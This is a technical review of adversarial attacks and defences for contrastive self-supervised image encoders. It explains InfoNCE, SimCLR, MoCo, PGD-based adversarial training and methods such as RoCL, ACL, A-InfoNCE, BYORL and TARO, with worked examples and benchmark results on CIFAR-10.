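# Adversarial robustness of contrastive self-supervised learning: attacks and defences on inputs and on features

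## Contrastive learning and adversarial examples: the basic ideas

Contrastive self-supervised learning trains a neural network, most often on images, without labels. The network learns to give similar feature vectors (lists of numbers that describe a picture) to two randomly altered copies of the same picture, and dissimilar ones to other pictures. Engineers then use the network as a starting point for tasks where labelled data are scarce, such as classification or object detection. Adversarial robustness is a network's ability to keep giving correct answers when somebody deliberately alters its input, usually by an amount that a person would hardly notice. The two subjects developed separately until about 2020, when several research groups began to study how easily an attacker can fool networks trained without labels, and whether such training can also make networks harder to fool.

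### From an image to a feature vector

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) described SimCLR, a method whose parts recur in most later work. SimCLR makes two views of each image by cropping it at random, resizing the crop, sometimes flipping it, then distorting the colours and blurring the result. An encoder turns each view into a feature vector of 2,048 numbers; the main experiments used ResNet-50, a standard image network. A small network called the projector maps this vector to 128 numbers, and the training loss is computed only on the projector's output. After training, SimCLR discards the projector and keeps the encoder.

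Discarding the projector after pretraining helps, since a linear classifier scored more than ten percentage points higher on the encoder's output than on the projector's. This is probably because the loss makes the two views of an image agree, which removes whatever differs between them, including information that a later task may need. Chen and colleagues rotated images during pretraining and then trained small networks to identify which of four rotations had been used. These networks were right 67.6% of the time from the encoder's output and 25.6% from the projector's, where guessing gives 25%. Discarding the projector also has a side effect for robustness, because an attack computed during pretraining runs through a projector that the finished system no longer contains.

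The choice of alterations matters as much as the network. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a network can match them by colour alone and learn little about objects. Distorting the colours prevents this. In the SimCLR experiments, no single alteration produced good features, even though the network could match the views almost perfectly. A matching task that is too easy can therefore produce poor features, which is a main reason some methods deliberately make the task harder.

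### The InfoNCE loss

Training takes each view in turn and treats its feature vector as the query. The feature vector of the other view of the same image is the positive. Feature vectors from other images are the negatives. Similarity here means cosine similarity: the product of two vectors after scaling both to length one, which gives 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. With a similarity $s^+$ between query and positive, similarities $s^-_1, \dots, s^-_K$ between the query and its $K$ negatives, and a constant $\tau$ called the temperature, the InfoNCE loss is

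$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(s^+/\tau)}{\exp(s^+/\tau) + \sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp(s^-_i/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the positive's share among all the candidates, and it lies between 0 and 1. In *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, He, Fan and colleagues (2019) interpret the formula as an ordinary classification loss with $K+1$ classes, in which the positive is the correct class.

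If the temperature is 0.2, the positive has similarity 0.8, and two negatives have similarities 0.3 and 0.1, dividing by the temperature gives 4, 1.5 and 0.5. The exponentials are 54.6, 4.48 and 1.65, which sum to 60.7. The positive's share is 54.6/60.7, or 0.899, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that share, about 0.106. An encoder that could not tell the three candidates apart would give each a share of one third and have a loss of 1.10.

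The temperature controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the nearest negatives. In the example, where the two negatives differ in similarity by 0.2, the nearer one weighs about 17 times as much as the farther one at a temperature of 0.07, 2.7 times as much at 0.2, and 1.2 times as much at 1. Setting the temperature too low or too high gives worse features. *Improved Baselines with Momentum Contrastive Learning* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2020) compares six temperatures with a two-layer projector on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The features were best at 0.2, where a linear classifier on them reached 66.2% accuracy, against 62.9% at 0.07 and 64.3% at 0.5.

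The method treats every image other than the query's own as a source of negatives, and without labels it cannot exclude images of the same class. Training therefore pushes two photographs of tabby cats apart just as it does a tabby cat and a lorry. A negative vector that comes from an image of the query's class is called a false negative. About one negative in a thousand is false in ImageNet, whose classes are roughly balanced, compared with about one in ten in CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes used in much of the robustness research.

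The loss is also often interpreted in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, but this interpretation is open to question. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced InfoNCE in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* and showed that, with $N$ candidates, $\log N$ minus the loss at its optimum is a lower bound on the mutual information between query and positive. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, argue that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. They built a corrected version that estimates it accurately, but the resulting features were no better in downstream tasks, the labelled tasks for which the encoder is later used. This suggests that the quality of the features does not come from estimating mutual information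 accurately.

### Two sources of negatives

SimCLR takes its negatives from the rest of the batch, the group of images that the network processes in one training step. A batch of $N$ images yields $2N$ views, so each query has one positive and $2(N-1)$ negatives. The largest batch in the experiments, 8,192 images, gives 16,382 negatives. The feature vectors are all up to date because the same encoder has just computed them, but large batches need a lot of memory. The Facebook group behind the temperature experiment estimated that a batch of 4,096 would need 93 gigabytes on each of eight graphics processors, while their own alternative used 5 gigabytes with a batch of 256.

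That alternative is Momentum Contrast, or MoCo, the method of He and colleagues. It keeps a queue of feature vectors from past batches. At each step the encoder computes the queries from one view of each image, a second encoder computes the positives from the other view, and the queue supplies the negatives. The new positives then enter the queue and the oldest batch leaves it. The number of negatives no longer depends on the size of the batch: the main experiments combined batches of 256 images with a queue of 65,536 vectors. (He and colleagues reserve the name "memory bank" for an older design that stores one vector for every training image. Many later papers use it for the queue.)

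The second encoder, or momentum encoder, exists because stored vectors go stale. Gradients cannot run back through thousands of stored vectors to update the network that produced them, so something else has to set that network's weights. Copying the query encoder after every step is the obvious solution, but then each batch in the queue comes from a noticeably different network, and the query faces negatives that no single encoder produced. MoCo instead moves the weights $\theta_k$ of the second encoder a little way towards the weights $\theta_q$ of the query encoder:

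$$\theta_k \leftarrow m\,\theta_k + (1-m)\,\theta_q$$

With the usual momentum $m = 0.999$, each step replaces one thousandth of the old weights. Kaiming He and colleagues compared values of $m$ using a queue of 4,096 vectors, which holds the last 16 batches. After 16 steps, the old weights still make up 98% of the mixture at $m = 0.999$, but only 19% at $m = 0.9$. A linear classifier on ImageNet reached 59.0% accuracy with $m = 0.999$ and 55.2% with $m = 0.9$. With $m = 0$, which is plain copying, training failed to converge.

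The queue mainly saves memory rather than improving the learning itself. In the same comparison, a batch-based version performed about as well as MoCo as long as it could fit the same number of negatives in memory. With small batches, however, the difference is large. After 200 passes through ImageNet with batches of 256, the improved MoCo reached 67.5% accuracy and SimCLR 61.9%.

### Adversarial examples

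An adversarial example is an input that differs slightly from an ordinary one but that the network gets wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that an attacker can make them with little computation. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers.

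An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace it with a different one, so researchers set a budget, ε (epsilon), for the change and choose a norm to measure it. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, each pixel value may change by at most ε. The $\ell_2$ norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the $\ell_1$ norm limits the sum of the sizes of the individual changes. *Adversarial Momentum-Contrastive Pre-Training for Robust Feature Extraction* (Xu, Li and Yang, 2020) uses budgets of 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 12 for $\ell_1$, which are common for CIFAR images with pixel values from 0 to 1.

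These budgets allow different attacks. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.74 and an $\ell_1$ norm of 96, far outside the other two budgets. The $\ell_1$ budget allows an attacker to change a dozen values from zero to full brightness, which the $\ell_\infty$ budget forbids. A claim of robustness is therefore hard to interpret without both the norm and ε.

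The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues needs one step. It computes the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the input $x$, which tells for each pixel value whether raising it would raise the loss, and then moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

The reasoning behind it comes from linear models. If a network's score were a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $w$, then changing each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign would shift the score by $\varepsilon w n$. With thousands of inputs, these tiny changes add up to a large shift. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so training on noisy images is a poor defence. Networks that Goodfellow and colleagues trained with such noise still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM examples.

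There is evidence against this reasoning as an explanation of why adversarial examples exist. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test in which an image and its FGSM counterpart did not lie in the same linear region of the network, and the FGSM direction crossed more boundaries between linear regions than a random direction did. FGSM works as an attack whether or not the explanation holds, but these crossings are a reason to expect that one large step will miss stronger attacks.

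Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. It starts at a random point within the budget, computes the gradient there, moves each value by a small step α in the harmful direction, pulls any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge, and repeats:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right)$$

The symbol Π stands for the projection back into the allowed range. The method is called descent because it descends on the negative of the loss. Suppose a pixel has the value 120 on the scale from 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. The value may then range from 112 to 128. If PGD starts at 117 and the gradient stays positive, the first five steps take the pixel to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth takes it to 129, which the projection cuts to 128, and the seventh leaves it at 128. FGSM would have moved it from 120 to 128 in one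 step. Over a whole image the two methods give different results, because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step and can reverse a pixel's direction when changes to other pixels have made its first direction wrong.

Both methods work with any loss that has a gradient, including one without labels. The instance-wise attack of Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, runs PGD on the contrastive loss itself. In the earlier example, the query had a similarity of 0.8 to its positive and 0.3 and 0.1 to the two negatives. Suppose an attack on the query's pixels lowers the similarity to the positive to 0.4 and raises the similarity to the nearer negative to 0.6, while the last stays at 0.1. Dividing by the temperature of 0.2 gives 2, 3 and 0.5, with exponentials of 7.39, 20.09 and 1.65. The positive's share drops from 0.899 to 0.254, and the loss rises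 from 0.106 to about 1.37. This is worse than the 1.10 from guessing uniformly among the three images, because the encoder now places the query closer to a negative than to its positive.

During training, attacked views also produce much larger corrections to the encoder than clean views, which it mostly handles already. In the gradient of InfoNCE, the pull on the query towards its positive is proportional to one minus the positive's share, so the attack increases the pull from 0.101 to 0.746 (each divided by the temperature), roughly a factor of seven.

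### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The standard defence is to train on the attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that nearly all later work uses. For a labelled image $(x, y)$ from the data distribution $D$, a permitted change δ and network weights θ, they solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

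The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and finds the permitted change to each input that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce this worst-case loss, averaged over the data. In practice, each training step runs PGD on the current batch, replaces the images with their attacked versions, and updates the weights. When the same images are used again, PGD starts afresh against the new weights.

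If the inner problem could be solved exactly, a small value of the whole expression would guarantee that no permitted change could cause a large loss. But PGD finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues therefore restarted it 100,000 times from random points around individual images, and found that the final losses lay close together with no outliers. From these experiments they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients will do much better than PGD, though they acknowledge that isolated worse points may exist. The outer step also lacks a full guarantee. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, shows that the gradient at the worst-case input gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss, but it assumes an exact maximum and a smoother function than these networks compute. The adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

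For CIFAR-10 they trained with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and seven PGD steps of size 2. The network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. The network and budget were the same throughout, so the fall from 56.1% to 45.8% is due only to stronger attacks. Robust accuracy, the share of correct answers under a stated attack, is therefore an upper limit that a better attack may lower, which is why many papers now also report accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. These figures assume a white-box attacker, who knows the weights. When the attacks came from an independently trained copy of the network, accuracy under seven-step PGD was 64.2%.

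The defence lowers accuracy on clean images and requires more computation. A wide network of the same family reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training. Seven attack steps add seven forward and backward passes to every update, so training takes roughly eight times the computation. Using FGSM for the inner problem would avoid most of the extra computation, but at large perturbation budgets the networks overfitted to the narrow set of changes that FGSM makes and showed no robustness against PGD. Some small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image.

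### Testing a pretrained encoder

An encoder alone does not predict classes, so researchers must add a classifier before they can measure accuracy. They do this in three ways, and published results are comparable only if they use the same one.

Linear evaluation freezes the encoder and trains a single linear layer on its features, using clean images and their labels. Test accuracy then measures the quality of the features, though imperfectly even without attacks. In the MoCo experiments of Chen and colleagues, stronger alterations gave lower linear accuracy than a better projector did (63.4% against 66.2%) but slightly better object detection. To measure robustness, the tester uses the labels to attack the encoder and linear layer together.

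In robust linear evaluation, the encoder also stays frozen, but the linear layer trains on attacked images. Xu and colleagues tested one of their encoders both ways on CIFAR-10. Training the layer on attacked rather than clean images lowered clean accuracy from 86.1% to 81.9% but raised accuracy under twenty-step PGD from 45.3% to 50.3%. This five-point gain in robust accuracy came from the last layer alone, so anyone comparing results across the two protocols would have wrongly attributed it to pretraining.

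Adversarial fine-tuning, the most extensive of these methods, unfreezes the encoder and trains the whole network on attacked, labelled images. Xu and colleagues did this for 100 passes through the data. The method usually makes sense when the goal is the most robust classifier and enough labels are available. Its results are less informative about the encoder, because supervised adversarial training can produce robustness by itself, as the CIFAR-10 results above show. The gain over the same training from random weights measures how much the pretrained encoder contributes.

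### What the adversary changes, and whom it stands for

So far the adversary has perturbed the input, but the min-max form does not require this. Goodfellow and colleagues asked whether it is better to perturb the input, the hidden layers or both, and found the evidence inconsistent. Earlier work had reported that perturbing hidden layers gave the best regularisation. But in Goodfellow and colleagues' own networks, hidden activations had no upper limit and grew until a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered.

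Contrastive learning makes altering features directly more attractive, since its loss takes feature vectors as inputs and a queue stores thousands of them. Qi and Shah's (2022) survey, *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks*, divides adversarial methods into input-level and feature-level ones. Input-level attacks change the pixels of one image, and these changes are discarded at the next training step. Feature-level adversaries change the feature vectors. One kind treats the stored negatives as learnable and keeps updating them across training steps to raise the loss. Qi and Shah stress that such methods often aim to improve accuracy on downstream tasks rather than protect against attacks.

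Papers with "adversarial" in the title differ in whether the adversary changes the raw input or a feature vector, and in whether it represents a real attacker who could make that change to a system in use. Someone who submits a photograph controls its pixels, and may or may not know the network's weights, but cannot write a vector of their choice into a training queue. A network trained against such vectors therefore still has to be tested against attacks on input pixels before anyone can call it robust.

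## Attacks on images without labels, and training against them

Attacks on classifiers normally start from the correct label. A pretrained encoder works without labels, but it can still fail under attack, because the systems built on it depend on which images it places close together. Gowal, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime*, show this by searching CIFAR-10 for the images whose feature vectors are most similar to that of an aeroplane photograph. The search returned images similar in looks or subject for the original photograph, but animals for an altered version that looks the same to a person.

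The encoder in that example came from BYOL, a self-supervised method that uses positives but no negatives. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports that the accuracy of ordinary BYOL encoders on ImageNet ranged from about 40% to 0.5% under PGD, depending on the attack's settings. Accuracy was 2.6% under Square, an attack that needs no gradients.

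### Making an encoder take one image for another

The instance-wise attack of Kim, Tack and Hwang, which runs PGD on the contrastive loss, changes one view of an image until the encoder matches it with some other image. Let $v$ and $v'$ be two views of the same image, $N$ the set of negatives, and $L(v;\{v'\};N)$ the InfoNCE loss with $v$ as the query and $v'$ as its positive. Each PGD step is then

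$$v^{i+1} = \Pi\left(v^{i} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{v^{i}} L(v^{i};\{v'\};N)\right)$$

The softmax gives most of the weight to the nearest negatives, so the attack tends to push the view towards particular images that the encoder already embeds close to it.

The attack starts from a randomly cropped and recoloured view of a photograph, so the same photograph yields a different attacked image each time it is used in training. Kim, Tack and Hwang used seven steps of size 0.007 within an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255 (about 0.031).

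### RoCL: the attacked view as an extra positive

Their training method, RoCL (robust contrastive learning), puts this attack inside a min-max problem. With θ for the weights of the encoder and π for those of the projector, it is

$$\min_{\theta,\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(v+\delta;\{v'\};N)\right]$$

The form is the same as in supervised adversarial training, except that the feature vector of $v'$ replaces the fixed label as the target. The same network computes this vector, so it changes with every update.

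In practice RoCL minimises a somewhat different loss. Writing $v^{adv}$ for the attacked view, it is

$$L_{total} = L(v;\{v',v^{adv}\};N) + \lambda\,L(v^{adv};\{v'\};N)$$

The first term takes one clean view as the query and gives it two positives, the other clean view and the attacked one. The second term takes the attacked view as the query and has a weight λ of 1/256. This weight gave the best robust accuracy of six values from 1/16 to 1/512, though accuracy varied by only three percentage points across them.

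With two positives, the numerator of the InfoNCE fraction becomes a sum. Suppose the query has similarity 0.8 to the other clean view, 0.2 to the attacked view, and 0.3 and 0.1 to two negatives. At RoCL's temperature of 0.5, the exponentials are 4.95, 1.49, 1.82 and 1.22. The positives together make up 6.44 of the total 9.49, a share of 0.679, and the loss is 0.387. Without the attacked view, the share would be 0.619 and the loss 0.479, so adding this positive lowers the loss despite its low similarity to the query. The gradient also pulls the query 3.3 times as strongly towards the clean view, which is already close, as towards the attacked one. If the attacked view were the only positive, the pull towards it would be nine times as strong. An implementation that gives each positive its own logarithm would therefore train considerably harder on the attacked views than one that follows the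 printed formula.

Kim, Tack and Hwang compared RoCL with SimCLR and two supervised defences on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 throughout. The supervised defences were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and TRADES, which also penalises differences between a network's predictions for the clean and attacked versions of an image. RoCL and both supervised defences used $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a budget of 8/255 in training. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

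| Method | Clean | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_\infty$, 16/255 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | $\ell_1$, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, linear evaluation | 91.25 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 2.08 | 25.76 |
| RoCL, linear evaluation | 83.71 | 40.27 | 9.55 | 63.82 | 76.17 |
| RoCL, robust linear evaluation | 80.43 | 47.69 | 15.53 | 66.19 | 75.05 |
| Supervised adversarial training | 81.63 | 44.50 | 14.47 | 59.26 | 55.74 |
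| TRADES | 77.03 | 48.01 | 22.55 | 57.93 | 53.79 |

RoCL's accuracy was 7.5 points lower than SimCLR's on clean images but almost 40 points higher under attack, even though RoCL's encoder was trained without labels. With a linear layer trained on attacked images, RoCL scored higher than supervised adversarial training at the main perturbation budget and nearly matched TRADES. At a budget of 16/255, TRADES scored clearly higher than RoCL.

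RoCL's advantage under the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ budgets, which none of these networks had been trained against, looks more impressive but is less certain. When the $\ell_2$ budget doubled from 0.25 to 0.5, the supervised network's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 59.3%, while RoCL's fell only from 66.4% to 63.8%. This small drop may reflect real robustness, or the attack may have stopped finding the harmful changes. Later results under the $\ell_\infty$ budget give some support to the second explanation. *Effective Targeted Attacks for Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2022) tested a RoCL encoder that scored 42.89% under twenty-step PGD but only 27.19% under AutoAttack. Running PGD for longer had not exposed this weakness in the original experiments, where going from 20 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by half a point.

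Fine-tuning the RoCL-pretrained ResNet-18 with supervised adversarial training gave 40.77% accuracy under attack, below the 44.50% from the same training started from random weights. Adding the contrastive loss during fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack to 49.66%.

The label-free attack also harms networks other than the one that produced it. Kim, Tack and Hwang attacked test images through RoCL's encoder and projector, then gave them to the supervised network, which classified 47.25% correctly. This attack did nearly as much damage as one using the supervised network's own weights, which left its accuracy at 44.50%. Images attacked through the TRADES network left it at 77.48%. With twice the budget, the attack from RoCL left the supervised network's accuracy at 47.42%, although a larger budget should have lowered it further.

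Training RoCL for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 took 41.7 hours on two GPUs. Qi and Shah suggest that most work on instance-wise attacks uses small, low-resolution datasets because attacking pixels takes so much computation.

### What the attack should maximise

RoCL's attack uses both the positive and the negatives. To test whether using both matters, Kim, Tack and Hwang replaced the contrastive loss in the attack with three simpler measures that only push the attacked view away from its positive. Cosine similarity did worst, giving 9.30% robust accuracy against 40.27% for the contrastive loss. Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two vectors, gave 21.05%.

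Squared distance did much better, reaching 40.12%. This was almost the same as the contrastive loss, and clean accuracy was higher, at 88.35% against 83.71%. The experiment therefore does not show that a good attack needs negatives. The 31-point gap between squared distance and cosine similarity is also puzzling. For vectors of length one, squared distance equals two minus twice the cosine similarity, so PGD would find the same attack with either. The gap must come from the vectors' lengths or another implementation detail.

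The choice of positive has a smaller effect. When the attack pushed the view away from the original image instead of from the second random view, robust accuracy fell to 36.6% and clean accuracy rose to 87.96%.

### One view, both views or two streams

RoCL attacks one view of each image. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, compared three arrangements under the name ACL. The one-sided form attacks one view and matches it with the other, which stays clean. The two-sided form attacks both views so as to drive them apart, then trains the encoder to bring them back together. The dual-stream form adds an ordinary SimCLR loss on the clean pair to the two-sided loss:

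$$L_{dual} = L(v, v') + L(v+\delta,\; v'+\delta')$$

Both terms have equal weight. ACL, like RoCL, takes its negatives from the batch, while Xu and colleagues' AMOC takes them from queues.

Batch normalisation, a standard layer in these networks, causes a problem for any method that feeds both clean and attacked images through one encoder. During training, the layer subtracts from each feature its average over the batch, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. At test time, it replaces the batch statistics with averages gathered during training. Clean and attacked images produce features with clearly different averages and spreads, so a single set of statistics describes neither group well. ACL therefore keeps two sets of normalisation parameters, one for clean images and one for attacked images, and shares all other weights.

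Jiang and colleagues tested the arrangements on CIFAR-10 by fine-tuning each pretrained ResNet-18 with the TRADES loss. If a network had two sets of normalisation parameters, they used the set for attacked images.

| Pretraining | Clean (%) | Under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 79.90 | 49.36 |
| SimCLR | 81.57 | 49.97 |
| Two-sided | 78.68 | 50.12 |
| One-sided, separate normalisation | 80.82 | 52.11 |
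| One-sided, shared normalisation | 75.15 | 35.60 |
| Dual-stream, separate normalisation | 82.19 | 52.82 |
| Dual-stream, shared normalisation | 73.15 | 40.10 |

Normalisation mattered far more than the placement of the attack. The one-sided and dual-stream forms differ by less than a percentage point in accuracy under attack when clean and attacked images have separate normalisation parameters, but both do worse than no pretraining when the parameters are shared. The two-sided form trains only on attacked images and so avoids the normalisation problem, but it lowers clean accuracy below that of random weights. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to overly aggressive training, since the encoder learns only from pairs that an attack has just pushed apart.

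With the same frozen convolutional weights, the dual-stream encoder's robustness depends heavily on which set of normalisation parameters it uses. A linear classifier trained on clean images scored 91.02% without an attack and 0.20% under attack when the encoder used the normalisation for clean images. With the normalisation for attacked images, the scores were 79.76% and 30.31%. Training the linear classifier on attacked images raised accuracy under attack to 44.22% with the normalisation for attacked images, but only to 0.28% with the normalisation for clean images. An engineer who loaded the clean-image parameters by mistake would get good accuracy on clean images but almost no robustness, and testing on clean images would not reveal the mistake.

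ACL's most striking results come from experiments with few labels. Jiang and colleagues pretrained an encoder on all the CIFAR-10 training images without labels, trained it in the ordinary way on the few labelled images, and used the resulting classifier to guess labels for the rest. Finally, they adversarially trained the original pretrained encoder on all the images, using both the true and guessed labels. They compared this with UAT++, a similar existing method without pretraining, and with pretraining on Selfie, an older task that teaches a network the positions of image patches.

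With 10% of the labels, the three methods had nearly equal accuracy under attack, at 51.09% for ACL, 50.43% for UAT++ and 50.37% for Selfie. With 1%, or 500 labelled images, ACL reached 50.67%, while UAT++ fell to 30.46% and Selfie to 37.75%. ACL's clean accuracy was 75.66%, compared with 41.88% for UAT++ and 53.54% for Selfie.

The guessed labels explain most of this gap. With 1% of the true labels, the ACL classifier labelled 86.73% of the training images correctly, the Selfie classifier 46.75% and the UAT++ classifier 37.67%. Ordinary contrastive learning is already known to produce good features from few labels, and Jiang and colleagues do not report results for the same procedure starting from a plain SimCLR encoder. The experiment therefore shows that contrastive pretraining helps when labels are scarce, but not how much of the help comes from attacking the images during pretraining.

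### Attacking images to improve clean accuracy

Some methods, such as CLAE (contrastive learning with adversarial examples), attack images during pretraining mainly to get better features for clean images. According to Qi and Shah, CLAE forms its positive pair from one view and an attacked copy of it, without a second random view. The two differ only by the attack's changes, which are chosen because the current encoder handles them badly. This is another way to keep the matching task from becoming too easy.

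*Enhancing self-supervised visual representation learning through adversarially generated examples* applies a related idea, using a separate generative network to produce difficult examples for SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam, which, like BYOL, uses no negatives. The paper claims gains in generalisation and robustness.

ACL's results only modestly support the hope of better clean accuracy. After adversarial fine-tuning, the dual-stream encoder beat SimCLR by 0.62 points on clean images. Under linear evaluation with the clean normalisation, it scored 91.02%, close to the 91.25% that Kim, Tack and Hwang measured for SimCLR with the same type of network. These figures come from different experiments, but they show no sign of a benefit.

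### When an attacked view resembles another image

RoCL and ACL train the encoder to treat an attacked view of an image as another view of the same image. Yu, Lou and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE*, argue that this can interfere with contrastive learning. A successful attack moves the view's feature vector close to that of another image, which is also one of the query's negatives. The loss then pulls the query towards the attacked view while pushing it away from a negative with almost the same feature vector. They call this conflict identity confusion.

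Training on an attacked view can pull a clean image towards a different image. Suppose the attacked view's vector coincides with that of a negative, both have similarity 0.3 to the clean query, and a second negative has similarity 0.1. With the attacked view as the only positive and a temperature of 0.5, the loss pulls the query towards the attacked view with a weight of 0.63 and pushes it away from the coinciding negative with a weight of 0.37. Because the two vectors are the same, the query is pulled towards that negative with a net weight of 0.25.

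The attacked photograph still shows the same object, and the purpose of the training is to correct the encoder's error. That error lies in the position of the attacked vector, but the ordinary loss moves the attacked and clean vectors towards each other, so it also pulls the clean one away from a position that may have been right.

Yu and colleagues accordingly make the movement unequal. Their loss, A-InfoNCE, splits the similarity between a clean vector $z$ and an attacked vector $z^{adv}$ into two parts:

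$$\mathrm{sim}^{\alpha}(z,z^{adv}) = \alpha\,\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(z,z^{adv}) + (1-\alpha)\,\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(z^{adv},z)$$

The bar means that only the first vector in the brackets receives a gradient, while the second stays fixed. Here α is a weight, not the step size of PGD. It doesn't change the value of the similarity, only how much each vector moves. At α = 0.5 the two vectors share the movement equally, and at α = 0.2 the clean vector makes only a fifth of it. Yu and colleagues call attacked views in this role inferior positives.

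They also raise α during training, from a low value towards 0.5, as the distance between clean and attacked vectors shrinks. They reason that an attack that no longer moves the vector far is just another alteration, like a crop.

Yu and colleagues also weight the negatives by similarity. An attacked view of one image serves as a negative for other images, and more similar pairs get more weight. This pushes an attacked vector harder away from a different image that it has landed close to. Nearby images may belong to the same class, which would make them false negatives, so the method subtracts an estimate of the false negatives' contribution. Qi and Shah also describe versions of RoCL and ACL that remove false negatives.

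On CIFAR-10, adding the two remedies to RoCL raised clean accuracy under linear evaluation from 83.84% to 85.69% and accuracy under PGD from 38.98% to 42.96%. In AdvCL, a stronger method that adds labels guessed by clustering, they raised accuracy under PGD from 51.00% to 52.65%. AdvCL's gain shrank to 0.4 points after adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network.

Tests of the separate parts only partly fit the explanation. Yu and colleagues built a simple model with two clean views and one attacked view per image. A fixed α below 0.5 raised its clean accuracy from 78.90% to 81.29% and left robust accuracy at about 50.2%, as expected if attacked views mainly spoil the positions of clean images. Letting α grow raised robust accuracy by about one point but removed most of the gain in clean accuracy.

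At α = 1, where only the clean vectors move, all images collapsed to a single point. Yu and colleagues take this as confirmation that attacked views pull clean images towards other images. The collapse fits their account, but the attacked vectors also receive no correction at that setting, which might cause a collapse by itself. Performance also fell when α went below 0.2, so some pull on the clean image seems useful.

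### Attacks when there are no negatives

Gowal and colleagues built their robust method, BYORL, on BYOL to avoid the extra computation that negatives require. In BYOL, an online network takes one view of an image and predicts the feature vector that a target network computes from another view. The target network's weights are a slow-moving average of the online network's weights, as in MoCo's momentum encoder. The loss depends only on the cosine similarity between the prediction and the target.

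BYORL attacks the online network's view so as to make that similarity as small as possible, then trains the online network to make it large again. With $\kappa$ for the online network, including its predictor, and $z'$ for the target vector, the loss is

$$L = 2 - 2\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\cos\left(\kappa(v+\delta),\,z'\right)$$

The two views then swap roles. Without negatives, nothing in the loss explicitly keeps different images apart, so the encoder can collapse to giving every image the same vector. Training for robustness increases this risk because no attack can change the output of a collapsed encoder, even though that encoder is useless. Gowal and colleagues found that the risk of collapse grew when they also required the online network to give the same prediction for clean and attacked views. Attacking through the target network made training less stable, because the online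 network then received only clean images and its normalisation statistics were wrong.

Against $\ell_2$ attacks with a budget of 128/255 (about 0.5), a linear classifier on BYORL features reached 75.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the labels, while the best earlier method had reached 72.91% with all of them. With all the labels and extra unlabelled images, BYORL reached 77.61%. The tests combined several strong attacks, including parts of AutoAttack.

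Kim, Ha and colleagues got very different results when they trained BYOL in the same way on a ResNet-18 against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of 8/255. Accuracy was 16.20% under PGD and 0.01% under AutoAttack. The two sets of results do not directly contradict each other, because Gowal and colleagues used ResNets of at least 34 layers and up to 40 attack steps during training, compared with 10 in the later experiments, and their headline figures concern a different norm. Still, the contrast suggests that BYORL's robustness depends heavily on the set-up.

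Kim, Ha and colleagues blame the attack. When the loss contains a positive and no negatives, moving the attacked view in almost any direction away from the positive raises the loss, so the attack ends up at an arbitrary point in feature space. That point may be far from every class boundary, and the encoder learns little from training on it. They support this with a proof that attacks without negatives produce smaller perturbations, but the proof covers a linear model with two classes and is weak evidence about deep networks.

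Their solution, TARO, gives each attack a target. For each image, it picks another image from the batch and changes the original's pixels to move its feature vector towards the target's. It favours targets that resemble the image and that the network is uncertain about. The choice uses no labels, yet about a third of the targets picked for aeroplanes were ships or birds, the classes that a supervised network most often confuses with aeroplanes. Choosing targets adds less than 5% to the training time.

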